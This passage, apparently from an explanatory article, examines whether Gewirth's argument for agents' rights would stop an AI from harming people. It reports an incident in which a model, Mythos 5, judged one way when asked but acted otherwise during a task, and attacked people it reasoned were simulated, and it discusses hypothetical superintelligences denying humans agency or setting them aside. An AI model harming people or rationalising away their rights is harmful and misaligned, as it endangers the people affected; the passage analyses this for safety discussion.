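The model gave one judgement when asked a question and acted differently during a task, perhaps without ever comparing the two, so this is not a case of an AI following a proof and rejecting its conclusion. A safeguard based on consistency works only if the agent makes that comparison and cares about the result. More capable models might notice more of their own contradictions, but they might also be better at explaining them away.

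The incident also counts against Loosemore's diagnosis, because Mythos 5 is a neural network. Loosemore blamed designs built from explicit logical rules and expected systems more like neural networks to be stable because they weigh many soft constraints at once.

### Who counts as an agent

Järviniemi and colleagues also found that Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated as part of the test, and that its justifications were invalid. An AI that reasoned this way could sincerely accept that every agent has rights and still attack people, because it had convinced itself that they were not real agents.

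An AI could also know that people are real but decide that they are not agents in the relevant sense. Kornai observes that people have often denied their opponents' rights by declaring them subhuman, and asks what would stop an AI from doing the same to humanity. Gewirth himself gave children and animals rights only in proportion to how close they come to having an agent's abilities. He counted normal adults as full agents, but a superintelligence might set the standard much higher and care as little about human freedom as most people care about the freedom of earthworms.

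One axiom of the computer-checked proof makes being an agent an essential property of whoever has it, so anyone who is an agent from their own point of view is also one from everyone else's. The theorem therefore covers people if they are agents. However, it does not give an AI a way to find out whether they are, or stop it from using a stricter definition of an agent.

Hooker doubts that Gewirth's argument applies beyond human agents. He offers a weaker argument about how people should treat machines. If people choose to deal with a machine as an agent, asking for its reasons and accepting its answers, consistency requires them to keep regarding it as one. Applied to how an AI treats people, this argument would protect them only if the AI had chosen to deal with them as agents.

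Even if all rational agents came to share the same values, those values might not include concern for people. *What might superintelligences value?*, an Oxford University Press blog post on the dispute between Hume and Kant, describes a scenario in which AIs discover some higher purpose as they come to understand the universe. An AI designed to be friendly to people might then realise that people do not matter, and reluctantly set them aside.

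Kornai suggests three ways to get AIs to recognise people. People could treat one another better, since a higher intelligence has little reason to look favourably on a species that lets its own members starve. Developers could build recognition into AIs so deeply, and make AIs value it so highly, that they would not want to remove it, but this is again a form of alignment. Or someone could prove that, to be safe, any agent must treat whatever looks and acts like an agent as one. Kornai has no such proof, but is certain that agents powerful enough to demand their rights "cannot be denied". People facing an overwhelmingly capable AI would lack that power, as did the creatures in Hume's example, who could not make anyone feel their resentment.
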